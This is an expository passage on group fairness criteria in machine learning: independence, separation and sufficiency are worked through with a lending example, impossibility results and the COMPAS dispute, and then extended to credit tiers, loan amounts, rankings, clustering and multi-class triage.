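# Group fairness criteria beyond yes-or-no classification: multi-class prediction, regression, ranking and clustering

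## Three fairness criteria for yes-or-no decisions

Group fairness criteria are statistical conditions for judging whether an algorithm treats different groups of people alike, for example men and women or different ethnic groups. Each criterion requires some statistic of the algorithm's output to be equal in every group. Researchers wrote the best-known criteria for decisions with two possible answers, such as whether to grant a loan or whether to label a defendant high-risk or low-risk. Many algorithms produce other kinds of output, such as one of several diagnoses, a salary figure, a ranked list of job candidates or a division of customers into clusters, and it isn't obvious what the criteria would mean for these. Most proposals for such outputs start from the yes-or-no versions.

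*Classification*, a chapter of the textbook on fairness and machine learning by Barocas, Hardt and Narayanan (2023), traces these ideas to research on educational testing in the 1960s and 1970s. Richard Darlington argued in 1971 that four such criteria are incompatible except in degenerate cases. Computer scientists rediscovered much of this work decades later.

### The ingredients, and one example

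Suppose a bank uses an algorithm to decide who gets a loan. The sensitive attribute, $A$, records which group an applicant belongs to. The true outcome, $Y$, is what is in fact the case: $Y=1$ if the applicant would repay, $Y=0$ if not. The prediction, $\hat{Y}$, is the algorithm's output, and the bank simply acts on it, so $\hat{Y}=1$ means a loan. A group's base rate is the share of its members with $Y=1$. (A real bank never learns whether the people it refused would have repaid, so $Y$ is harder to get hold of than the notation suggests. The example ignores this.)

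The bank has 200 applicants, 100 in group a and 100 in group b. In group a 50 would repay, and in group b only 20 would, so the base rates are 50% and 20%. The algorithm is imperfect in the same way for both groups: it approves 80% of the people who would repay and 10% of the people who would not. A confusion matrix is a table counting how often each true outcome received each prediction. Here are the matrices for the two groups, stacked:

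| | Approved | Refused | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Group a, would repay | 40 | 10 | 50 |
| Group a, would not repay | 5 | 45 | 50 |
| Group b, would repay | 16 | 4 | 20 |
| Group b, would not repay | 8 | 72 | 80 |

Approved applicants who would repay are true positives, and approved applicants who would not are false positives. Refused applicants who would repay are false negatives, and refused applicants who would not are true negatives. Dividing by the row totals gives the true positive rate (40/50 in group a and 16/20 in group b, both 80%) and the false positive rate (5/50 in group a and 8/80 in group b, both 10%). Dividing by the column totals gives the positive predictive value, the share of approved applicants who would repay (40/45 in group a, about 89%, and 16/24 in group b, about 67%).

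Which answer counts as "positive" is a convention that varies by field. In lending, a positive prediction favors the applicant. In criminal risk assessment, it usually means "high risk", so a false positive is the error that hurts the defendant.

### Independence, separation and sufficiency

Independence is the condition that the prediction is statistically unrelated to the sensitive attribute, written $\hat{Y} \perp A$. Knowing which group an applicant belongs to then gives no information about the applicant's chance of a yes. For yes-or-no decisions researchers call this demographic parity or statistical parity, and it comes down to equal selection rates:

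$$P(\hat{Y}=1 \mid A=a) = P(\hat{Y}=1 \mid A=b).$$

The bank fails demographic parity because it approves 45% of group a and 24% of group b. The moral idea behind the criterion is that all groups have an equal claim to whatever is being allocated, so each should get a proportional share. The formula doesn't use the true outcome, so an auditor can check demographic parity without knowing who would have repaid.

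A group's impact ratio is its selection rate divided by the highest selection rate of any group. Under the four-fifths rule, or 80 percent rule, which comes up in discussions of US disparate impact law, a ratio below 0.8 is suspect. Group b's ratio is 24/45, or about 0.53.

Separation requires that, among people with the same true outcome, the prediction be independent of the sensitive attribute: $\hat{Y} \perp A \mid Y$. Hardt, Price and Srebro (2016) introduced this condition to machine learning as "equalized odds" in *Equality of Opportunity in Supervised Learning*. For a yes-or-no decision, it means equal true positive rates and equal false positive rates, so the bank's algorithm satisfies it. They also proposed a weaker version, equal opportunity, which covers only people with the favourable true outcome. Under this version, applicants who would repay must have the same chance of a loan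 in both groups, but applicants who would not repay need not. The reasoning behind separation is that people who are alike in the relevant respect should be treated alike, and that no group should bear more than its share of the algorithm's mistakes.

Sufficiency swaps the roles of $Y$ and $\hat{Y}$, so that among people with the same prediction, the true outcome should be unrelated to the sensitive attribute: $Y \perp A \mid \hat{Y}$. A "yes" should be right equally often in both groups, and so should a "no". The bank meets neither requirement. Its approvals are right 89% of the time in group a and 67% in group b, and 18% of the people it refuses in group a (10 of 55) would have repaid, compared with 5% in group b (4 of 76). The requirement for "yes" predictions alone is called predictive parity. Sufficiency ensures that a prediction means the same thing in both groups. If a "yes" is less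 reliable for group b, a loan officer who sees the output has a reason to look at the applicant's group as well.

Many algorithms first compute a score, such as an estimated probability of repayment, and then approve everyone above a cut-off. For scores, sufficiency is close to calibration within groups, which means, for example, that about 70% of the people in each group who score 0.7 turn out to have $Y=1$. *Fair prediction with disparate impact* (Chouldechova, 2017) explains why a calibrated score does not guarantee predictive parity at a cut-off. Two groups' scores can be distributed differently above the cut-off, and then the share of approved people with $Y=1$ differs between the groups even though each score means the same thing in both.

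None of the three independence statements is limited to two classes. Hardt and colleagues point out that their definition of equalized odds applies to outcomes of any kind, including multi-class, continuous and structured ones. The restriction to yes-or-no decisions comes from translating the statements into familiar rates, which people usually look at and argue about.

### A criterion is a condition, a measure is a number

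A fairness criterion requires exact equality, which almost never holds on real data, so people report a fairness measure, a number for how far a system is from meeting the criterion. One criterion can have many measures. For demographic parity, the bank could report a difference of 21 percentage points or an impact ratio of 0.53. These measures can rank systems differently. A system with selection rates of 2% and 1% has a smaller difference than the bank, at 1 percentage point, but a worse ratio, at 0.5.

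Benger and Ligett, in *Mapping the Tradeoffs and Limitations of Algorithmic Fairness*, define a more general measure, a "deviation" from each of the three criteria, using a family of quantities that includes mutual information (how much knowing one variable reveals about another). With a suitable member of the family, the deviation is zero exactly when the criterion holds. They note that the deviation is an average over the population, so a small group can fare badly without changing it much. Taking the worst case over groups avoids this but puts a lot of weight on rare cases, which are hard to estimate.

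### Why the criteria conflict when base rates differ

Because the bank's algorithm has equal error rates in groups with unequal base rates, it fails the other criteria.

Take selection rates first. If both groups have true positive rate $t$ and false positive rate $f$, then a group with base rate $p$ has selection rate

$$tp + f(1-p) = f + (t-f)\,p.$$

With the bank's numbers this is $0.1 + 0.7p$, which gives 45% and 24%. The selection rate depends on the base rate unless $t = f$, and an algorithm with $t = f$ approves good and bad borrowers equally often, so its predictions are worthless. Demographic parity and equalized odds can therefore hold together only if base rates are equal or the predictions carry no information about the outcome. (The argument relies on $Y$ having two values, and with three or more classes there are exceptions.)

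Equalizing the selection rates would force the bank to make errors in one group or the other. If it raises group b's approvals from 24 to 45, at least 25 of those loans go to people who would not repay, because only 20 people in group b would. That group's false positive rate then rises to at least 31%. If the bank instead cuts group a's approvals to 24, it turns away at least 26 of the 50 people there who would repay.

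Sufficiency fails for a related reason. Wrong approvals come out of the pool of people who would not repay, and that pool has 80 people in group b against 50 in group a. Right approvals come out of a pool of 20 against 50. The same error rates thus give 8 wrong approvals to 16 right ones in group b, and 5 to 40 in group a. Chouldechova puts the relationship into one equation, in which PPV is the positive predictive value and FPR and FNR are the false positive and false negative rates:

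$$\mathrm{FPR} = \frac{p}{1-p}\cdot\frac{1-\mathrm{PPV}}{\mathrm{PPV}}\cdot(1-\mathrm{FNR}).$$

If PPV is equal across groups but $p$ differs, FPR and FNR cannot both be equal unless the algorithm never gives a wrong yes. For the bank to reach 89% reliable approvals in group b while still approving 16 of the 20 good borrowers, it could make only 2 wrong approvals. That is a false positive rate of 2.5%, a quarter of group a's, and achieving it would take a better algorithm. Full sufficiency is stricter because it also covers refusals. If group a's results stay as they are, the bank would have to approve fewer than 3 of the 100 people in group b and refuse almost nine in ten of those who would repay.

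Independence and sufficiency also conflict when base rates differ across groups. A group's base rate is a weighted average of the share of approved applicants who would repay and the share of refused applicants who would repay, with the selection rate as the weight on the first. Sufficiency makes both shares equal across groups and independence makes the weights equal, so if both criteria hold, the base rates must be equal too.

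Kleinberg, Mullainathan and Raghavan (2016), in *Inherent Trade-Offs in the Fair Determination of Risk Scores*, proved a similar result for scores. They considered calibration within groups together with two conditions that generalize equal error rates: people with $Y=1$ should receive the same average score in each group, and so should people with $Y=0$. All three conditions can hold at once only if prediction is perfect or the groups have equal base rates. If the conditions hold only approximately, the data must still be close to one of those two cases. The theorem applies however the scores are produced, including when a person assigns the probabilities.

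Benger and Ligett show that separation and sufficiency are occasionally compatible in non-trivial cases. When the data reveal the sensitive attribute, they find a continuous trade-off between violations of the two criteria, so a designer can accept a small violation of each rather than having to satisfy one fully at the other's expense.

The conflict became famous through COMPAS, a tool that scores the risk that US defendants will reoffend. In 2016 the news organisation ProPublica reported that COMPAS falsely flagged black defendants as future criminals at almost twice the rate of white defendants. Northpointe, the company behind the tool, answered that a high-risk label was equally reliable for both groups. The data supported both claims, which relied on different fairness criteria. Using ProPublica's data on 6,150 defendants in Broward County, Florida, Chouldechova found base rates of 51%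 for black defendants and 39% for white defendants. With base rates this far apart, predictive parity makes some imbalance in error rates unavoidable. Among people who did not reoffend, the odds of a high-risk label were 2.6 times as high for black defendants as for white defendants, and 1.72 times as high after adjustment for age, sex, prior offences and the severity of the charge.

The criteria also conflict in credit scoring. Barocas and colleagues analyze US Federal Reserve data from 2003 on about 174,000 people in four racial groups, assuming that a bad loan costs a lender six times what a good one earns. Choosing each group's cut-off to maximize profit gave Asian borrowers twice the true positive rate of black borrowers. Equalizing acceptance rates left the black group with a false positive rate more than three times that of the Asian group, which means many more loans to people who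 then fell seriously behind on their debts. In the original analysis by Hardt and colleagues, a single cut-off for everyone earned more than equalized odds, which earned more than demographic parity. These comparisons cover only changes to the cut-offs on an existing score, and a lender who could retrain the score might lose less profit by meeting a fairness criterion.

### Which criterion should win

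It is usually mathematically impossible to satisfy all three criteria at once, so one has to choose among them. People disagree about the choice even for yes-or-no decisions, where at least the meaning of each criterion is fairly settled.

Critics of independence usually object that it ignores who is qualified. Barocas and colleagues imagine a company that hires at the same rate from two groups, but chooses carefully from one and carelessly from the other. The company satisfies independence, but more of its hires from the second group fail, which makes that group look worse later. Chouldechova thinks the criterion suits employment and admissions, where a proportional share can be a goal or a legal requirement, but finds it hard to justify for predicting crime.

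Separation avoids that problem, but when base rates differ, the most accurate predictor will generally have unequal error rates. Making them equal can mean predicting less accurately for some group than the bank or court could. Defenders reply that higher error rates tend to fall on groups that are already disadvantaged, and that having to report error rates by group gives organisations a reason to collect better data. Separation also treats $Y$ as a stand-in for merit, and $Y$ may be a poor one. For example, the COMPAS data record only detected offences. Chouldechova cites FBI figures according to which police cleared 46% of violent crimes and 19.4% of property crimes. If the chance of being caught differs between groups, error rates and predictive values computed from such data can be misleading.

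Sufficiency may be too weak a requirement. Ordinary training often satisfies it, at least approximately, if the algorithm can detect group membership from the data, and imposing it would then change very little. Barocas and colleagues trained a standard model to predict income from US census data, without any fairness intervention, and its scores were close to calibrated for the three largest racial groups and for both sexes.

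Appeals to general principles don't settle the matter either. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Algorithmic Fairness* entry observes that "treat like cases alike" supports both sides of the COMPAS dispute, depending on whether "alike" means having the same true outcome or the same score. Equality of opportunity doesn't single out one criterion either, since *A Moral Framework for Understanding of Fair ML through Economic Models* (2018) derives statistical parity, equality of odds and parity of predictive values as special cases of it. Among the philosophers the encyclopedia surveys, Brian Hedden holds that calibration within groups is the only statistical criterion necessary for fairness, because without it the same score is different evidence for different people. Lily Hu objects that no imperfect algorithm is calibrated for every group a person belongs to, so the score has no single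 fixed meaning even with calibration. Deborah Hellman treats a difference between groups in the ratio of false positives to false negatives as a sign of possible unfairness that needs investigating, since base rates also affect the ratio. *Shapley meets Rawls* (Amri-Jouidel, Kemel and Mussard, 2026) treats the choice of criterion as a matter of ethical values.

Some of the disagreement may come from judging a prediction without considering how it is used. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy describes a risk tool with more false positives among black inmates. The tool looks unfair to them if a high score keeps someone in prison, but they have much less to complain about if a high score gets someone a place in a helpful programme, even though the confusion matrix is the same.

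## What a yes-or-no decision supplies that other problems lack

Most research on group fairness concerns yes-or-no decisions. Caton and Haas (2020) report this pattern in the literature they surveyed for *Fairness in Machine Learning*, and it has lasted. *Fairness Research For Machine Learning Should Integrate Societal Considerations* (Bian and You, 2025) lists 20 fairness measures, 17 of which are defined only for two classes.

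The criteria are also easier to understand for such decisions. A bank manager with no statistics can grasp "the same share of each group gets a loan". That ease comes less from the formula than from six features of the lending problem:

1. One answer is favourable. Nearly everyone who applies for a loan wants a yes, so equal approval rates mean equal shares of something people want. Mitchell, Potash and colleagues (2018), in *Prediction-Based Decisions and Fairness*, give this as one motive for demographic parity. If one decision is better for people whatever their true outcome, as with release from custody or a college place, then an auditor can judge the allocation from the decisions alone.
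2. One rate describes a group's whole distribution. A bank that approves 45% of a group refuses 55%, and there is nothing more to know about how its answers are spread. Comparing two groups comes down to one gap, and it is obvious which group is behind.
3. Each true class has one kind of error. The bank can misjudge a good borrower only by refusing, and a bad one only by approving. The true positive and false negative rates therefore sum to one, and as Mitchell and colleagues point out, equalizing one member of such a pair equalizes the other.
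4. The true outcome is on record. Borrowers repay or they don't, and the bank finds out. Otherwise nobody could compute an error rate.
5. One person's result does not fix another's. The bank can approve one applicant without refusing somebody else, so it makes sense to judge the system by averaging over separate decisions.
6. The output means the same thing before and after the model runs. "Approved" meant a loan before anyone trained the model, and it will still mean a loan after the next update. The bank can commit to a criterion in advance and hold two different models to it.

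The argument is that a criterion is easy to interpret when the problem has all six features, and that losing any of them has a specific drawback.

### One lender, five tasks

Suppose the lender takes on four more tasks. It assigns borrowers to four credit tiers, each with its own interest rate. It sets the amount each person may borrow. It ranks applicants for a hardship fund, which pays out from the top of the list until the money is gone. It groups its existing customers into segments for marketing. The table shows which features each task has.

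| Feature | Approve or refuse | Credit tier | Loan amount | Ranking for a limited fund | Customer segments |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| One favourable answer | Yes | Partly: better and worse tiers, but no single "yes" | Partly: more is usually better | Partly: higher is better, but how much better depends on the fund | No, until someone decides what each segment gets |
| One rate per group | Yes | No | No | No | No |
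| One kind of error per true class | Yes | No | No | No | No: there are no true classes |
| True outcome on record | Partly: only for people approved | Partly: only at the interest rate charged | Partly: only for the amount lent | Partly: only for people funded | No |
| One result does not fix another | Yes | Yes | Yes, unless loans share a budget | No | No |
| Fixed meaning | Yes | Yes | Yes | Partly: a position depends on who else applied | No |

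Grazioso, Naccarella and colleagues (2026), in *Rethinking Fairness Metrics for Multi-Class and Multi-Group Assessment*, list credit tiers among the legally relevant decisions that are not binary. For example, 30%, 20%, 20% and 30% of group a might fall into four tiers ordered from cheapest to most expensive, compared with 20%, 30%, 30% and 20% of group b. A larger share of group a then gets the best loans, but a larger share also gets the worst. Whether group a is better off overall depends on how much each step between tiers is worth, which can't be determined from the percentages. Errors are also more complicated, because a borrower who belongs in the second tier can be put in any of three wrong ones, and being put in the cheapest saves her money. *Fairness in multi-class multi-group classification problems via contextial coherent risk measures* (2026) gives the absence of true and false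 positives as the reason the binary approach doesn't carry over straightforwardly.

The record of true outcomes also gets worse. With tiers, the lender learns whether someone repaid at the rate it charged, but not whether she would have repaid at another. The rate can also cause the outcome. Makhlouf, Zhioua and Palamidessi (2020), in *Machine learning fairness notions*, warn that an applicant who gets an exorbitant rate becomes very likely to default, which would make the bad tier look like a correct prediction. With loan amounts, a customer who repays $8,000 might also have repaid $12,000, but the record shows only that $8,000 was not too much.

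In the ranking, moving one applicant up pushes another down. *Fairness in Ranking* (2021) treats this as the crucial difference from classification, where each person gets a label independently of everyone else. The hardship fund is still a fairly simple case, because repayment is a fact about the borrower. *Fairness in Information Access Systems* (2021) contrasts this kind of decision with search engines and recommender systems. A borrower's estimated risk should not depend on which loan officer is using the tool, but search results often should depend on who is searching, and users disagree about what is relevant.

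The segments have none of the six features. A clustering algorithm groups similar customers and numbers the groups arbitrarily. Being in segment 3 is neither good nor bad for a customer until the marketing department decides whether to send that segment cheap loan offers or nothing. *Fair Clustering* (Dickerson, Esmaeili and colleagues, 2024) makes this point with segments that see advertisements for jobs at different levels of pay. It also quotes Ben-David, who wrote that clustering "does not have a well defined ground truth". The lender therefore has no correct segment to compare with the one each customer was assigned.

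### But the formulas still apply

A good objection is that the three criteria, as statements about random variables, were never limited to two classes. Grazioso and colleagues write out independence and separation for any number of classes, with the yes-or-no versions as special cases. For numerical predictions, *Fair Regression* (Agarwal, Dudík and Wu, 2019) defines statistical parity as independence between the prediction and the sensitive attribute, as in the yes-or-no case. Caton and Haas note that much of the early work on test fairness dealt with continuous outcomes, so fairness criteria did not begin with yes-or-no decisions alone.

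The objection is right about the formulas for multi-class prediction and regression. For rankings, someone first has to choose the random variable, for example a person's position in one list or their average position over many. For clustering, only independence can be written down, because separation and sufficiency both depend on a true outcome, which clustering lacks.

Besides a criterion's formula, people want the relaxed versions they use in practice, the ability to estimate it from data, and the moral meaning that made it attractive. Any of these can fail to transfer to other problems even when the formula transfers.

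Equal opportunity, one of the relaxed versions of the group fairness criteria, needs a favourable true outcome, but among four credit tiers no single class is the favourable one. Grazioso and colleagues label equal opportunity and its counterpart for false positives "Not generalizable" and propose substitutes. They do extend predictive parity to several classes, by requiring predictions of every class to be equally reliable across groups. On a yes-or-no problem, this version is stricter than the original because it also covers the "no" predictions.

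Agarwal and colleagues describe earlier work on numerical predictions that settled for limited forms of independence, such as a lack of correlation between the prediction and the sensitive attribute. With two groups, that means equal average predictions. In a yes-or-no problem, equal averages guarantee full independence, because the average of the zeros and ones is the approval rate. They don't guarantee it for loan amounts. A lender could offer $10,000 to everyone in group a, and $20,000 to half of group b and nothing to the other half. The average offer is the same, but the groups are treated very differently.

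The criteria are harder to estimate without a yes-or-no decision, even when every outcome is known. *Classification* explains that with two groups and a yes-or-no decision, eight numbers are enough to check all three criteria, one for each combination of group, true outcome and prediction. With four tiers there are 32 combinations, so the bank's 200 applicants would average about six per combination. For loan amounts, independence requires equal shares of each group above every possible cut-off, and Agarwal and colleagues identify this uncountable set of constraints as the main obstacle. They handle it by rounding predictions to a grid. This works well enough for independence, but separation compares people with the same true outcome, and hardly any borrowers have the same one if it is a precise sum of money.

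The moral meaning of a fairness criterion is the hardest thing to transfer from yes-or-no decisions to other problems, and no calculation can show that the transfer has succeeded. Mitchell and colleagues hold that the mathematics has no meaning apart from the social setting in which people build and use a model. In clustering, for example, the most prominent fairness criterion requires each cluster to contain a proportional mix of groups, which looks like demographic parity applied to clusters. Dickerson and colleagues imagine using it to assign pupils to schools in a city where the groups live in different districts. The schools would be mixed, but many pupils in both groups would have to travel much further, and if the distances are large enough, both groups end up worse off. *Welfare-Centric Clustering* (2025) makes a similar argument with groups of points that lie far from all the others.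 These examples are constructed and don't measure actual harm, and a city might well think mixed schools worth the travel, but they show that a clustering can satisfy the criterion and still leave the people it was supposed to help worse off.

Separating the kinds of transfer also helps explain some apparent contradictions in the literature. Hardt and colleagues' definition of equalized odds already covers several classes, yet *Fairness Overfitting in Machine Learning* (2025) describes extending it to them as "an open challenge". The challenge is to turn the definition into a loss, a single quantity that a training procedure can reduce, and there is no accepted way to do that.

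A single number can summarize the disparity across many classes, but an auditor can't tell from that number alone which group is worse off. Grazioso and colleagues take the largest gap over all classes and all pairs of groups, which gives a value between 0 and 1 however many classes there are. An auditor can set a limit on that value. But a gap of 0.2 in the lender's tiers could mean that group b gets too few of the cheapest loans or too few of the most expensive ones. In a yes-or-no decision, the group with the lower approval rate is the one that is worse off.

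### Yes-or-no decisions that break the pattern

If the six features simply came with having two possible answers, every yes-or-no problem would have them, and many don't.

In bail decisions, a judge releases or detains a defendant, and the data include re-arrests only for those released. The bank likewise lacks outcomes for the applicants it refused. Mitchell and colleagues discuss two workarounds. One is to fit a model to released defendants and apply it to everyone, although there may be kinds of defendant whom no judge ever released. The other is to assume that all defendants of those kinds would have offended. They think such assumptions are unlikely to hold. An auditor can still measure demographic parity, which uses only the decisions, and can check half of sufficiency by comparing how often released people from each group were re-arrested. The auditor can't measure separation from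 these data, because its error rates depend on what the detained people would have done.

A fixed number of places causes a different problem. Suppose the bank has money for only 50 loans. Of its 200 applicants, 70 would repay (50 in group a and 20 in group b), so even with perfect foresight it must turn away 20 good borrowers. Equal opportunity requires lending to the same fraction of good borrowers in each group, which means about 36 loans for group a and 14 for group b. Demographic parity requires 25 each, so at least 5 of group b's loans would go to people who would not repay. Both criteria are still easy to compute, but a refused good borrower is no longer necessarily a mistake by the model, and one group can gain loans only if the other loses them. A criterion meant for distributing errors is now partly distributing scarce loans, and that use needs its own justification. *Fairness in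 Ranking* classes this kind of selection as a special case of ranking that ignores the order among those chosen.

Some yes-or-no problems have no favourable answer. When software labels photographs of faces as male or female, neither label benefits the person shown. Mitchell and colleagues cite an audit which found that such products misclassified darker-skinned women most often. That finding makes sense without a favourable answer because it concerns errors, but equal opportunity could not be applied here because it requires a favourable class. Even a loan is not always favourable, since lending to someone who cannot repay may damage their credit score.

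Predictions can also change the outcomes they predict. *Classification* gives the example of a student who is flagged as likely to drop out, gets extra help and stays. In the data, this successful intervention looks like a false positive.

Only two of the six features, the single rate per group and the single kind of error per true class, follow arithmetically from having two possible values. They hold in every yes-or-no problem and generally fail once there is a third class. The other four belong to a simplified picture of lending, and problems with any number of classes may have them or lack them. For example, a model that sorts tissue samples into ten diagnoses, each of which a pathologist later confirms, has a better record of true outcomes than a bail court does.

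The yes-or-no form is often a simplification. Mitchell and colleagues point out that a judge can set bail or order supervised release, and that a loan officer decides on terms as well as approval, but that research often reduces both decisions to two options. Agarwal and colleagues report that practitioners often resist tools that recommend a yes or no, because these limit their autonomy, and that scores and rankings don't have this drawback. Repayment is also reduced to two outcomes. In the Federal Reserve data behind the credit-scoring comparison in *Classification*, a person counts as a bad risk after, for example, a payment 90 days late, however much of the debt the lender later recovers. Some of the clarity of the yes-or-no criteria therefore comes from leaving out such details before measuring fairness. For example, a bank that approves both groups equally often satisfies demographic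 parity even if it charges one of them a ruinous interest rate.

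## Multi-class prediction: which errors should be equal

Hospitals sort patients into routine, urgent and emergency cases, and recruitment sites guess people's occupations from their biographies. These problems are closer to yes-or-no classification than ranking and clustering are, and the formulas for the three criteria still apply. But they allow many more kinds of error, and most of the disagreement about multi-class fairness is over which kinds should be equally common in every group.

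### The criteria for K classes

Number the classes from 1 to $K$. For any two groups a and b, independence requires

$$P(\hat{Y}=k \mid A=a) = P(\hat{Y}=k \mid A=b)$$

for every class $k$. Separation requires

$$P(\hat{Y}=k \mid Y=j, A=a) = P(\hat{Y}=k \mid Y=j, A=b)$$

for every true class $j$ and predicted class $k$, and sufficiency requires

$$P(Y=j \mid \hat{Y}=k, A=a) = P(Y=j \mid \hat{Y}=k, A=b)$$

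for the same combinations.

Independence compares the groups' selection rates for the $K$ classes. These rates sum to one in each group, so $K-1$ comparisons are enough. Separation compares the groups' confusion matrices row by row, where a row gives the share of people in one true class who are predicted to be in each class. These shares also sum to one, so a row needs $K-1$ comparisons and the matrix needs $K(K-1)$. The natural choice is to compare error rates, one for each way of mistaking one class for another. Sufficiency also needs $K(K-1)$ comparisons. For each pair of groups, independence, separation and sufficiency need 1, 2 and 2 comparisons respectively for a yes-or-no decision, 3, 12 and 12 for four credit tiers, and 9, 90 and 90 for ten diagnoses.

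### Substitutes for equal opportunity

One obstacle to extending equal opportunity is the lack of a single favourable class. Another is that with three or more classes, the true positive rate gives the share of a class's cases that were predicted correctly, but not which wrong classes were predicted for the rest. Anyone who wants a weaker version of separation therefore has to decide which true classes to include and whether it matters which wrong class is predicted.

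*MIFair* (2026), a framework that measures unfairness as the mutual information between predictions and group membership, lets the designer either pick one class or cover all of them. Most other work covers all of them and differs on how to treat the errors. Suppose a hospital's triage software has handled 100 emergency patients from each of two groups:

| True emergencies | Labelled emergency | Labelled urgent | Labelled routine |
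|---|---|---|---|
| Group a | 80 | 15 | 5 |
| Group b | 80 | 5 | 15 |

Recall, the usual multi-class name for the true positive rate, is 80% for emergencies in both groups, but group b's emergency patients end up in routine care three times as often as group a's.

*Blackbox Postprocessing for Multiclass Fairness* (Putzel and Lee, 2022) defines multi-class equal opportunity as equal recall across groups for every class. The software passes that test for emergencies. Grazioso and colleagues call the same condition diagonal equality, because the correct predictions lie on the diagonal of the confusion matrix. It takes $K$ comparisons instead of $K(K-1)$, but it does not check whether groups are given the same wrong classes at the same rates, so it misses the difference in the table. Dentcheva and Tian regard this as a more fundamental problem than any in the two-class case (*Fairness in Multi-Class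 Multi-Group Classification Problems via Contextual Coherent Risk Measures*, 2026).

Putzel and Lee think equal recall can be enough when every class is favourable, as when a college decides whether an admitted student gets ordinary admission, a scholarship or a place in an honours programme. Even then, equal recall does not constrain which wrong class students are given, so misclassified students in one group could get money while those in another get only prestige.

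Another criterion, which Grazioso and colleagues call off-diagonal equality, requires each type of error to be equally common in every group. They prove that this is equivalent to full separation. Recall for a class is one minus the sum of that class's error rates, so if all the error rates match across groups, recall matches too. They keep the criterion because its measure behaves differently when equality is only approximate. If two types of error for the same class are each 10 points more common in one group, the largest gap in error rates is 10 points, but the gap in recall is 20.

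Putzel and Lee also propose an intermediate "classwise" condition. It requires that groups have equal recall for every class and that each class receive the same share of wrong predictions in every group. They present it as looser than separation because a group can trade one error for another. But as written, the second requirement depends on how common each true class is in the group, so when base rates differ, a system can satisfy separation and still fail the classwise condition.

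Equal overall accuracy is the simplest substitute and keeps the least information. Grazioso and colleagues describe a triage system that is right for 85% of patients in every group, but in one group all the errors are routine patients labelled urgent, and in another they are all emergencies labelled routine. Accuracy also depends on base rates. Suppose a system correctly labels 95% of routine patients and 70% of emergencies in both groups. If 90% of group A's patients are routine and the rest are emergencies, its accuracy there is 92.5%. If group B's patients are split evenly between the two, its accuracy there is 82.5%, although a patient with a given condition has the same chance of a correct label in either group.

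Finally, some criteria average the gaps, under names such as mean equalized odds and average odds difference. Boubekraoui, d'Aloisio and Di Marco (2026), in *A Generalised Exponentiated Gradient Approach to Enhance Fairness*, use one for several classes. For each class, they treat all other classes as one and average the gap in the true positive rate with the gap in the false positive rate. They then take the largest average over the classes. The gaps keep their signs, so they can cancel. Suppose the software finds 90% of group a's urgent patients and 80% of group b's, and wrongly labels 10% of group a's other patients urgent and 20% of group b's. The average for the urgent class is then zero, even though group b gets worse predictions on both counts.

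### The same name for different formulas

A reader can't tell from the name "equal opportunity" which of these conditions a multi-class system meets. Zhang, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Demystifying the Optimal Fair Classifier in Multi-Class Classification*, use it for equal recall in every class, as Putzel and Lee do. Grazioso and colleagues found the same condition elsewhere under the names "overall accuracy" and even "equalized odds". Alghamdi, Hsu and colleagues (2022), in *Beyond Adult and COMPAS*, use "overall accuracy equality" to mean equal overall accuracy across groups, but Grazioso and colleagues trace a second formula with that name to Purificato and colleagues. The second formula measures how often predictions of each class are right and adds up the results, so a group whose predictions of three classes are right 90%, 50% and 70% of the time counts as equal to one with 50%,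 90% and 70%.

| Name | Used by | What has to match across groups |
|---|---|---|
| Equal opportunity | Hardt and colleagues | Recall for the one favourable class |
| Equal opportunity | Putzel and Lee; Zhang and colleagues | Recall for every class |
| Equalized odds | Alghamdi and colleagues; Zhang and colleagues | Every entry in every row of the confusion matrix |
| Average odds difference, as a measure of equalized odds | Boubekraoui and colleagues | For each class, the average of two rates |
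| Overall accuracy equality | Alghamdi and colleagues | Share of all predictions that are right |
| Overall accuracy equality | Purificato and colleagues | Reliability of predictions, summed over classes |

Papers that use the same condition may measure violations of it differently. Grazioso and colleagues subtract one group's rate from another's. Alghamdi and colleagues divide a group's rate by the rate for the whole population and require the ratio to be within a set tolerance of 1. If two groups are the same size, a rare confusion that happens to 1% of one group and 3% of the other has a difference of 2 points, but each group's rate is 50% away from the overall rate. A common confusion, at 40% and 50%, has a difference of 10 points, but each group's rate is about 11% away from the overall rate. The common confusion is therefore worse by the first measure, and the rare one is worse by the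 second. With ten classes, most confusions are rare, so the choice of measure can determine the result.

### Ordered and unordered classes

All these formulas treat the classes as interchangeable labels. That suits occupations better than triage levels.

When classes are ordered, errors differ in direction and size. Putzel and Lee discuss predictions of whether someone will reoffend within one, two or three years, or never. Predicting three years for someone who reoffends after one is much worse than predicting three for someone who reoffends after two. Putzel and Lee conclude that each specific error rate should be equal across groups. Grazioso and colleagues give the example of a lending system that wrongly rejects 15% of one group's subprime applicants and 45% of another's. Its other errors might be upgrades to the prime tier, which applicants would welcome.

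Separation covers all of these errors but weights dangerous and harmless ones equally. A 5-point gap in the rate of emergencies labelled routine counts as much as the same gap in the rate of routine patients labelled urgent. Putzel and Lee's method lets a designer set a penalty for each type of error in each group, but the penalties are part of the accuracy objective, not the fairness condition.

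Ordered classes also let the lender ask, at each step of the scale, whether a borrower got this tier or a better one. That makes $K-1$ yes-or-no questions, each with a favourable answer, and equal opportunity makes sense for each of them. Take the earlier example in which group a is spread over four tiers, from cheapest to most expensive, as 30%, 20%, 20% and 30%, and group b as 20%, 30%, 30% and 20%. Group a is ahead at the first step (30% against 20%), the groups are level at the second (50% each), and group b is ahead at the third (80% against 70%). This still doesn't rank the groups, because someone would have to weigh group a's lead at the first step against group b's lead at the third.

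When a recruitment site predicts people's occupations, the favourable prediction for each person is their true occupation. A nurse labelled a surgeon gains nothing and misses the nursing jobs. Equal recall is therefore a sensible reading of equal opportunity here. It is much less convincing for credit tiers, because a borrower would rather have a tier that is too good than the correct one.

The best-known study of this kind is *Bias in Bios* (2019), for which De-Arteaga and colleagues collected almost 400,000 online biographies and trained classifiers to predict which of 28 occupations each person had. Within each occupation, the classifiers' recall tended to be lower for the underrepresented gender. A recruiter relying on such a classifier would make the existing imbalances worse.

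### Turning many gaps into one number

Ninety gaps are too many to set limits on one by one, so researchers usually summarize them. Grazioso and colleagues justify using the largest gap by appealing to John Rawls's theory of justice, under which a system is only as acceptable as its treatment of the worst-off group. The connection is loose, since the largest gap may be for an error that does little harm.

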